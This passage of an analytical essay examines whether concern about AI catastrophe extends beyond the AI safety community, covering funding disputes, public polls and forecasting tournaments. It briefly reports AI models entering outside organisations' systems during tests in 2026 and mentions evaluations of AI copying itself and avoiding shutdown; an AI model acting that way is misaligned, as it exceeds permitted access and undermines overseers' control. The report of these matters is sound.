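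A varied list is good evidence against the claim that only secular progressives could support the community's demands. It can also show that people were willing to take risks for their views. When Bannon and Moore signed the statement, the White House was openly hostile to its message. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, whose publisher receives money from FLI, notes that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had recently dismissed existential risk. A week earlier, David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". Signing was unlikely to help either man's standing with the White House, although Bannon risked little with an audience that already distrusted Silicon Valley.

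Employees of AI companies have more to lose. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* counts researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), which is hostile to effective altruism, reports that more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a separate statement in July 2026. They urged the White House to slow their companies down just as many of them were about to become rich from the companies' success. Most of them were presumably sincere, but their signatures are poor evidence that the concern arose independently of the AI safety community, because its ideas have circulated in both companies for years.

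People can also sign a statement without giving anything up. Musk, the most prominent signatory of FLI's 2023 pause letter, was quietly founding an AI company at the time to compete with the laboratories he wanted to pause, as O'Brien recalls.

### The "doomer industrial complex"

In November 2025 Sacks claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion manufacturing Americans' distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations and concluded that they formed a top-down movement rather than a grassroots one. He also cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

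Weiss-Blatt explained the total in a post reproduced in the link collection *Test Information Space*. Two summaries of the funding came to $500 million and $883 million, but neither included FLI's $665 million. Adding it brought them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, so FLI accounts for roughly half of the total. Roytburg describes the billion as covering efforts to study or reduce existential risk, which would include technical research and policy work. The sum may be a fair estimate of the field's funding, but not of spending on public opinion.

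The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), mostly paid for other things. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* puts its AI safety grants at $336 million since 2014, including about $50 million in 2024. According to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, the funder made AI safety a priority in 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that donors concentrated on persuading elite institutions for most of the following decade. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI at Coefficient Giving, attributes most concrete progress to people working behind the scenes and calls public argument "a small portion of the needed work".

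Grants of this kind are more likely to have influenced specialists than the public. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told Brownell that the abundance of money had probably influenced junior academics entering the field. Grants can also go to people who already hold the belief. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, a Canadian campaigner, became convinced of the danger after he began reading about it in 2015, including a book that Nick Bostrom co-edited. In 2022 he received two grants, worth $104,000 in total, from a fund linked to effective altruism. The grants helped him spread a belief he already held and had probably got from the community's writing.

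Spending aimed directly at the public began later and is much smaller, as far as anyone has documented it:

| Spending | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss-Blatt's estimate for the whole field | $1.1–1.5 billion | Studying and reducing existential risk |
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants, according to Longterm Wiki | $336 million since 2014 | Research, policy and other work on AI safety |
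| FLI's 2026 advertising campaign, according to Hardin | Up to $8 million | Advertisements in five states |
| FLI's programme for online creators, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer | $100,000 a month planned | Videos and other content about AI safety |

FLI's advertisements and a year of its creator programme would together cost about $9 million, less than 1% of the $1 billion Sacks cited. This total leaves out other groups, such as the British non-profit ControlAI, whose payments to creators are not public, but it is far too small to support the claim that $1 billion went into a publicity campaign.

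ControlAI's paid videos drew far more views than its own YouTube channel, which received just over 8,000 in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. View counts don't measure whether anyone was persuaded, and even the presenters may not have been. Hank Green, who made the *SciShow* episode, said afterwards that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

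Journalism could be a more powerful channel of influence. The Tarbell fellowship pays reporters' salaries for up to two years while they cover AI at outlets including Bloomberg, TIME, The Guardian and NBC News. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile account, says that much of the fellowship's money comes from Open Philanthropy. These placements could give the funder influence over what millions of people read. To show that this influence shaped readers' opinions, a critic would need to find that Tarbell's reporters wrote more alarming stories than their colleagues did, and that readers believed those stories.

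The timing fits Sacks's claim poorly. FLI launched its creator programme in 2025, and its advertising campaign began in February 2026, three months after he complained that the public's distrust was artificial. The 2023 open letters were earlier, but their publicity came mainly from news coverage of famous signatories. His comparison with China can't settle the matter, because the two countries differ in far more than their exposure to AI safety groups. He would need to show that American opinion of AI worsened when the spending rose, or that it was worse than in similar countries where the funders were less active.

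An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied to Sacks that AI has enormous potential but also poses unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". Groups funded by Open Philanthropy had helped persuade some of those leaders, so it was partly citing its own influence as independent support. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a better answer. He said most people worry about the risks of cheating, bias and job losses, "not the ones the billionaires talk about". If he is right, the campaign about extinction risk did not create most of the public's distrust of AI, but that distrust is also not evidence that the public shares the concern about extinction.

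Critics have since produced larger totals. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* counts $5.9 billion already spent by effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic, and another $37.8 billion they have pledged. But $3.9 billion of that spending is Coefficient Giving's total grants for all causes, and only about 8% of the funder's giving has gone to AI safety, by Longterm Wiki's figures. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's use of Bull Moose Project's figures "deceptive". Bull Moose Project also found that 99.8% of the donors' political giving went to Democrats, which is more relevant to the homogeneity charge. This finding supports the critics' description of who funds the community's work, and gives conservatives a reason to check the community's claims carefully.

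### Spending by the AI industry and its allies

The community's opponents are also spending heavily. Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with Trump back super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that these groups accuse "doomers" of holding back progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, and that Sacks has launched his own super PAC. Innovation Council Action said it would spend $100 million promoting Trump's AI policy, about eleven times the combined cost of FLI's advertisements and a year of its creator programme. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, so AI companies are funding both sides.

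The sides have not always been so separate. Open Philanthropy, which Sacks accuses of turning the public against AI, once gave OpenAI $30 million, according to Brownell.

Super PACs exist mainly to influence elections, so their spending is not directly comparable with spending to spread a belief. In June 2026, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, lost a congressional primary centred on AI safety. Voters may not have heard the argument for catastrophe, so his defeat doesn't show that they rejected it. Similarly, a million views of a sponsored video don't show that the audience accepted the argument.

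## General publics in the United States and other countries

Polls of representative samples are the fairest evidence of whether ordinary people find AI catastrophe credible because, like the surveys of machine learning researchers, they include people who do not. They are much weaker evidence of why people find it credible. The share of Americans who appear to fear AI catastrophe has ranged from 4% to 76%, depending largely on the question.

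### How the wording changes the answer

Two organisations polled Americans in April 2023, within weeks of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, and got very different results. YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group close to effective altruism, asked 2,444 adults narrower questions. In summer 2024, it also asked 1,452 Britons to name likely causes of extinction without giving them a list.

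| Question | Pollster and country | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | YouGov, United States, 2023 | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| How likely is AI to cause extinction, at any time? | YouGov, United States, 2023 | 44% very or somewhat likely |
| How likely is it within 50 years? | Rethink Priorities, United States, 2023 | 22% moderately likely or more |
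| How likely is it within 10 years? | Rethink Priorities, United States, 2023 | 9% moderately likely or more |
| Which one of these causes of extinction is likeliest? | Rethink Priorities, United States, 2023 | 4% chose AI |
| Which of these causes are likeliest? (up to three) | YouGov, Britain, 2023 | 17% chose AI |
| Name three likely causes (no list) | Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | 9% named AI |

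Some of the spread comes from the ambiguity of the word "concerned". Rethink Priorities points out that a respondent could use it to mean that extinction is likely, that it would be terrible, or that the thought makes them anxious. When the group asked Americans how much they worried about AI in daily life, 72% said only a little or not at all.

The 4% includes only the people who ranked AI first, not everyone who takes the risk seriously. Respondents could pick only one cause, and 42% picked nuclear war. Someone who gave AI a one-in-five chance of ending humanity could still have thought nuclear war more likely.

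In Britain, 17% of people chose AI from YouGov's list, but only 9% named it when they had to think of answers themselves. Most people filled all three blank spaces but chose only about two items from the list, which partly explains why climate change rose from 38% to 58%. AI's share fell despite these extra answers. Rethink Priorities suggests that the idea may not occur to people until someone mentions it, or that they may be embarrassed to bring it up. When the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such dangers, asked without a list, 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people named AI.

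Nine per cent of British adults is several million people, and very few of them can have any tie to the AI safety community. But Rethink Priorities counted any answer that mentioned robots, so some respondents may have been thinking of a film.

Answers to prompted questions can also be very imprecise. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults about AI for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become too advanced for humans to control. Yet Android Central (2025) reports that 61% of the same sample thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least 24% must therefore have called both of the last two outcomes likely. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other. Wiener thought that even an unintelligent machine could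 escape control, and people can call two rival futures "somewhat likely". But few of those who gave both answers can have had the AI safety community's argument in mind, because it depends on machines becoming more capable than people.

### Probabilities and the answer format

In another American survey, Rethink Priorities asked people for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was about 15%, and the most common was about 1%. Taken literally, the median answer makes the typical American three times as pessimistic as the typical machine learning researcher, whose 5% covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

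In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Ezra Karger and colleagues showed that the public's numerical estimates of AI risk may mean little. They asked college graduates how likely extinction from AI was, using two formats. Some gave a percentage, while others saw examples of rare events and then gave odds in the form "1 in X". The two groups' typical estimates differed by a factor of almost a million.

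Both question formats influence the answers. People asked for a percentage seldom go below 1%, so someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible may still give a number that implies a serious danger. Giving examples of unlikely events, such as lightning strikes, lowers the answers because it suggests that a tiny number is expected. Katja Grace argued that researchers who meant one in a million would have written 0% or 1%. Among the public, 1% was the most common answer, so many people may have meant a chance that small.

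If the format can change an answer this much, most respondents probably had no estimate in mind before the pollster asked. The public's 15% therefore does not confirm the researchers' 5% or the community leaders' 25%. The tiny odds don't show that the public dismisses the danger, either.

People's ranking of dangers is more stable. In Britain, AI ranked below nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids whether or not people saw a list. Americans' answers looked similar in August 2025. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 55% chose nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction, 34% chose climate change and 26% chose a pandemic.

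### American polls in 2026

The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than other voters to name AI as a top issue.

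The gap between belief and concern is bigger among these voters than among machine learning researchers, who could say that a 5% danger was less pressing than misinformation. Voters who call extinction likely can't explain their low concern that way. They may expect it in the distant future or think that politicians can't prevent it, or they may not believe it in the way they believe that prices are rising.

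The autumn polls found higher levels of concern, but they asked about weaker claims. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who thinks the possibility is real but remote could share that concern. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This is closer to a worry about loss of control, but the harm need not be catastrophic.

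Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. "Human control" can mean stopping a superintelligence from taking over, or having a person instead of a program decide who gets a loan. The reporters spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, whose main worry was that self-driving lorries would take his job.

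Journalists sometimes make such answers sound stronger by describing perceived risk as fear or terror, though people can see a moderate risk of something without being terrified of it. In mid-September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a "moderate risk". Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) the same day, and two days later Futurism covered a Politico poll in an article titled *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026).

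Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, which pools results from many surveys, reports average support of 63% across five questions about banning superintelligence, though all five came from one organisation in one country. Supporting a ban is no more specific than signing the 2025 statement. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked about the steps of the argument separately. Two-thirds of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, but only 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. So most of the people who accepted the premise did not accept the conclusion, at least on that timescale.

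Some sponsors of these polls campaign on AI risk, but the wording of the questions has affected the results more than the sponsor has. The Seismic Foundation says it uses media and data to raise awareness and "encourage action". The AI Policy Institute, which lobbies for regulation, commissioned a 2023 poll in which 76% of American voters said AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Quinnipiac, CBS News and AP-NORC do not campaign on the subject, and Quinnipiac's figure was nearly as high, at 73%. The 4% and 9% figures came from Rethink Priorities, which has ties to effective altruism.

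### Who is concerned

Most religious Americans share at least the mild concern that Quinnipiac measured, which we would not expect if secularism produced the belief. About 27% of Americans are non-religious, according to the comparison with readers of Astral Codex Ten. Even if all of them were among the 73% who were concerned, concerned religious people would still make up 46% of the population, or 63% of all religious Americans.

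Party makes little difference to public concern about AI, although the AI safety community leans heavily to the left. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could threaten humanity's existence. When Rethink Priorities made Americans choose the most likely cause of extinction, 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI. The gap probably reflects the format, because far fewer Republicans chose climate change and so more of them had to choose something else. The same effect may explain why, in Britain, voters for the right-wing party Reform UK seemed the most likely to mention AI, although the party's manifesto had not raised concerns about it.

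Women were more concerned about AI than men in Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). But American men were somewhat more likely than women to choose AI as the most likely cause of extinction, and British men also mentioned it slightly more often, though that difference could be due to chance. So women's greater concern about AI in general is not good evidence that a community with more women would estimate a higher risk of extinction.

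The age differences are more consistent with the homogeneity argument, since most of the AI safety community is young and older Americans were less inclined to think extinction from AI was at all likely. Among Britons, education had no clear effect on who mentioned AI, so at least in that survey the concern was not limited to graduates.

### General unease

Many polls that journalists cite as evidence of fear include no questions about catastrophe. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an October 2026 survey in which fear of AI outranked fear of a loved one dying or becoming seriously ill. People can fear AI because of scams, job loss or chatbots' effects on their children.

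The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked Americans about AI's effects on 13 areas of life, which did not include human survival. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that 69% expected AI to harm privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61% expected it to harm children's safety online, and 58% expected it to harm jobs. Medical research was the only area where more people expected AI to help (57%) than to harm (16%).

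Attitudes toward AI have also become more negative in Britain. The Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) found that the share of adults who disagreed that AI would benefit them rose from 14% in November 2023 to 27% in June 2026, while the share who agreed stayed at a little over a third. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year, and from 30% to 20% among people under 30.

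Even measures of the public's general mood about AI depend on who asks and how. *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), from Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, reported that 36% of Americans felt positive about AI and 33% were concerned. The Pew Research Center found that year that half of Americans were more concerned than excited.

Unease about AI is only loosely connected to belief in catastrophe. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, people who expected AI to do more harm than good were much more likely to worry about it in daily life, but the link between worry and expecting extinction within 50 years was weaker.

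### Differences between countries

Four large surveys have compared attitudes across countries:

| Survey | Countries | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2025 | 25 | About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited, but only 16% of South Koreans |
| Ipsos, 2025 | 30 | 59% of respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, and 52% said such products made them nervous |
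| Seismic, 2025 | 5 (United States, Britain, France, Germany, Poland) | 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity |
| Public First, 2026 | 15 | Americans and Canadians were the most negative about AI's effect on society, and Nigerians the most positive |

None of these results is about catastrophe. A survey by Public First, a British research firm unconnected with the campaign group Public First Action, came closest. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that many of the firm's 18,000 respondents described scenarios where AI "takes control", and that just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. The Argument's figure was only 6%, but the American voters it polled could name only two issues and were choosing among present-day political problems.

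Asian publics are generally the most optimistic about AI. Stanford University's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that excitement in the Ipsos survey was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half of respondents were nervous. In Public First's poll, Nigerians were the most positive, and Vietnamese and Indians were among the next most positive.

Researchers usually explain this by what people expect AI to do for them. Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey* says that people in emerging economies see AI as a way to better healthcare, public services and financial services, while people in rich countries associate it with job losses and disinformation. Zhang and Johnson also point to hopes of economic growth. Income can't be the whole explanation, because South Korea is rich and among the least worried countries in Pew's survey. Trust in government may also contribute. Only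 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 76% of Indonesians and 81% of Singaporeans.

Sampling may exaggerate the contrast between countries. Online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach people who are younger, more urban and better educated than average, as Stanford HAI warns about a University of Melbourne survey of workers in 47 countries. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review by the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, though they can also be more concerned about particular risks. A representative Nigerian sample might therefore be less optimistic about AI.

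This evidence does not show that publics around the world share the AI safety community's concern, as some defenders say, or that Asian optimism is a rejection of that concern, as some critics say. A person in Jakarta can expect AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks and still think it might end in disaster, as many machine learning researchers do. In India, nervousness about AI rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025 while excitement also rose slightly, which suggests that the two can coexist.

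The best international evidence on concern about catastrophe comes from Ready Research's pooled figures. Across questions asked in up to ten countries, an average of 49% of respondents expressed concern about extinction or catastrophic risk, and 62% about superintelligence or loss of control. The pollsters raised these risks themselves, so the figures show that people in several countries will say the danger worries them when asked about it, but not that they rank it highly or would have thought of it unprompted.

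If the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe had spread from a community based in Britain and the United States, those publics should be among the most concerned, and both are more pessimistic about AI than most. But fear of losing office jobs would produce the same pattern, and polls of general attitudes toward AI can't distinguish the two explanations. Researchers who earned their first degree in Asia gave a higher probability of catastrophe than those educated in the West, so the optimism of Asian publics does not extend to specialists educated there.

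### Where the public's concern comes from

Paid outreach to the public could not have created the concern that YouGov measured in April 2023, because the Future of Life Institute began paying online creators in 2025. But at the time of the poll, the institute's pause letter had been in the news for weeks, and Bostrom's book had been out since 2014. A poll about extinction from before that year would be a much better baseline.

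Surveys from before ChatGPT do not necessarily fill the gap. One, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, included AI in a list of global risks. Its *Topline questionnaire* defines the AI item as consequences of AI that cause "widespread harm to humans, the economy, and the environment". This definition covers anything from mass unemployment to extinction, so the answers cannot show how many people already feared extinction.

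Science fiction is the most obvious alternative source of public concern about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that *The Matrix*, *Terminator*, *Westworld* and *Ex Machina* have given the public its images of machines taking over. They did not test whether people who had seen the films were more afraid. A proper test would compare similar people who had and hadn't seen them, which is hard when nearly everyone knows the plots.

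Some indirect evidence comes from how people react to descriptions of AI. In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI to Americans as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked without that description, and 48% did. The two polls also offered different answers to choose from, but Rethink Priorities suspects that the phrase made people imagine hostile machines. Ipsos similarly found that 51% of respondents worldwide had confidence in AI built for single tasks such as translation, and that confidence fell when people heard terms like "super intelligence". If a few words can have this effect, people probably already associate them with something frightening.

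The public's forecasts also suggest that people did not get their fear from the community's argument. In a study summarised in the AI Index, experts and the public predicted AI's progress, and where they disagreed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. Experts thought that generative AI would assist with 80% of American working hours by 2030, while the public thought 10%. People in the AI safety community are alarmed largely because they expect rapid progress. Someone who expects little to change by 2030 but tells a pollster that AI may destroy humanity has probably not followed the same reasoning.

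If the public fears AI because of films, the AI safety community did not cause that fear, but the fear is not evidence that AI is dangerous either. The community may have absorbed the same fear, since Yudkowsky's readers grew up with the same films as everyone else.

Warnings can still change opinions. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Concern could therefore spread through the news, although an effect measured just after reading may not last.

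Existential risk seems less effective than other concerns about AI at getting people to act. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, covering children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk did worst overall. According to the paper's abstract, it came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six. The Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, got a similar result from 3,467 British adults in March 2026. On its 100-point index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100 and human extinction scored 14.

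These results support a modest version of the homogeneity charge. Trippenbach and colleagues, who consider themselves part of the AI safety community, write that warnings of mortal danger moved all of them to act, and that the community's members seem "unusual in their ability to engage" with such messages. If so, the community selects for people who respond strongly to a remote and abstract threat. That could explain why so few others devote their careers to the threat, but it would not show that the community's belief is wrong.

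### The reported fall from 67% to 36%

Some campaigners, citing the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, have claimed that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. If that were true, it would count against the view that the public increasingly agrees with the AI safety community.

The survey alone can't show such a fall, because Seismic ran it only once, in June 2025. The earlier number must have come from another poll, probably with different wording or different countries. Seismic's press release did not list any decline among the main findings. Trippenbach and Scala, who both work at Seismic, cite the same survey as evidence that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60%. The reported fall most likely comes from comparing answers to different questions, so it should not count as evidence for either side.

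### After the incidents of summer 2026

Between late July and early September 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. A pollster could measure the effect of this shared evidence only by having asked similar people the same question before and after the disclosures.

Quinnipiac asked one general question before and after the disclosures. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which Quinnipiac described as little changed since its March 2026 poll. Opinion had also been steady in Annenberg's surveys just before the disclosures. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country was 42% in February and March and 39% in June and July, a difference well within the margin of error. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people both times, and their opposition to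 local data centres rose from 49% to 61%, so the surveys could detect a change of opinion.

Fear of catastrophe may still have risen, because a person could think that rogue agents threaten humanity without expecting any effect on their own daily life. Comparing The Argument's 27% in June with Quinnipiac's 73% in September cannot show whether it did, because the first figure is the share of voters who called extinction likely and the second is the share of adults who were concerned about a potential threat. YouGov (2025) has repeated its question about the end of the human race and found that concern had already risen during 2025, so a higher figure after the incidents might only continue that trend.

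The incidents also coincided with a wave of warnings. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, where he had previously worked, of acting irresponsibly. According to SmarterArticles, a senior safety researcher at one of the leading companies then put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. By the time Quinnipiac published its poll, Americans had heard about both the break-ins and the predictions. Any rise in concern could be a response to public evidence, to the opinions of people influenced by the AI safety community's ideas, or both.

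After weeks of news about rogue agents, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents doing so. The community's leaders might not object to this ranking, since most of them wanted more work on preventing people from seizing power with AI. But the public put human malice ahead of loss of control even though the recent news should have favoured the opposite answer.

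## Groups that heard the arguments and were not persuaded

People who cite unlikely allies of the AI safety community rarely mention the groups that studied its arguments and rejected them, although in the earlier illustration one such group outweighed two that agreed. This section covers only groups that have engaged with its arguments. That excludes optimistic publics in Asia, who may never have heard them, and the sceptics around President Trump, who argued mostly about China and the economy. It includes expert forecasters, scholars of AI ethics and several eminent AI scientists, all of whom know the arguments well.

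### The 2022 persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gave people who disagreed about humanity's future several months to change each other's minds. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the 169 participants, who were split almost evenly between "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

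The tournament ran from June to October, ending just before ChatGPT came out. According to Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with FRI, participants first forecast alone, then in teams of only specialists or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the fourth and final stage, they read another team's reasoning and revised their answers. FRI rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. Because nobody could collect a prize after human extinction, FRI rewarded people on questions like that for predicting what other participants would say.

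The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. When FRI asked about AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.1% and 12%. Ezra Karger and his colleagues, who ran the tournament, reported that few participants had changed their minds by the end, even though the tournament offered money for persuading others.

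The superforecasters' estimate was 0.38%, so they clearly rejected the 25% that the community's leaders gave, even though the leaders were also counting permanent disempowerment. But 0.38% is still about one chance in 260, and the superforecasters considered AI the most likely single cause of extinction, so they agreed with the community that the danger exists but thought it was much smaller.

The experts' higher estimate is not fully independent of the AI safety community. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore reflect the community's influence on experts, or its success in attracting those who were already worried, rather than the experts' greater knowledge.

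Another group of skilled forecasters gave an estimate close to those of the community's leaders. Samotsvety Forecasting, a team with a strong record in public prediction contests, put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. Several of its members are superforecasters. But its founders said that recruiting some members through social connections had left the team "a bit more EA-skewed", and most members had at least read a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI. They may have been persuaded by a good argument that the tournament's superforecasters had not studied, or they may have joined a team of people already inclined to accept it. In either case, skill at forecasting does not by itself lead people to a low estimate.

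Superforecasters are also homogeneous, because they tend to use the same method. They usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust from there. Human extinction has never happened, so this method starts with a very low estimate. By Barnett's standard, agreement among dozens of superforecasters on a small number is much weaker evidence than dozens of separate opinions. But they had some advantages over the pastors and politicians who agreed with the community. They had months to question specialists, and they were used to judging small probabilities, which matters because the answer format alone can change the public's estimates by a factor of nearly a million. They also had no stake in the answer. FRI has received grants from Coefficient Giving, so it had no obvious reason to want a low number.

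### What divided the two sides

The deadlock may have arisen because the superforecasters had never properly understood the argument. FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller project, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. FRI recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. FRI had picked people because they disagreed, so neither number describes any wider population.

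The participants read and discussed each other's arguments, then looked for "cruxes", meaning events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. FRI calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close the gap between the two sides by only about one percentage point out of twenty. Neither side moved substantially towards the other, so Rosenberg (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, presents the project as a study of the limits of this kind of exchange.

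FRI concluded that the two sides disagreed about what would happen long after powerful AI arrived, because they started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which made a rapid end to humanity seem very unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that more capable species have often driven less capable ones to extinction. FRI found that misunderstanding, lack of effort and different expectations about the next few years were not the main causes of the disagreement.

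Neither assumption comes from studying AI, and people who share one will agree with each other for the same reason the chicken-sexers do. The diagnosis gives the homogeneity charge some support, because a community that recruits people with the second assumption will find its conclusion natural. But it applies equally to the sceptics, who share the first assumption.

The two sides were much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics put the probability that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), published by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the effective altruism movement, highlights this result. Estimates that far ahead deserve very little trust, but these suggest that the sceptics mainly doubted that a catastrophe would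 come soon. If so, rapid progress in AI ought to matter to them.

### Forecasts since the tournament

By 2025 FRI could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and the specialists 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the specialists' 24.6%.

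That is a poor record on the most relevant subject. Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green technology. FRI also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. The scores therefore don't vindicate the people who feared AI, and the sceptics' general reputation for accuracy doesn't settle the matter either.

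Superforecasters have since revised their view of how powerful AI will become. In 2025 FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. METR (2025), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published results from another FRI survey about whether the growth rate of the effective computing power behind AI would triple by 2029. Superforecasters put the probability at 8% and experts at 20%.

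By spring 2026 the superforecasters had caught up with the experts. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers that 264 LEAP members gave nine months apart about AI's importance in 2040, on a scale up to 10. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, twice the experts' increase. The answer they most often rated most likely changed from "technology of the decade", like credit cards, to "technology of the century", like electricity. If a majority of the panel ever agrees that artificial general intelligence exists, superforecasters expect this to happen in 2047 and experts in 2050.

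About 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. Evidently, a person can accept that AI will be very powerful without sharing the AI safety community's concern about catastrophe.

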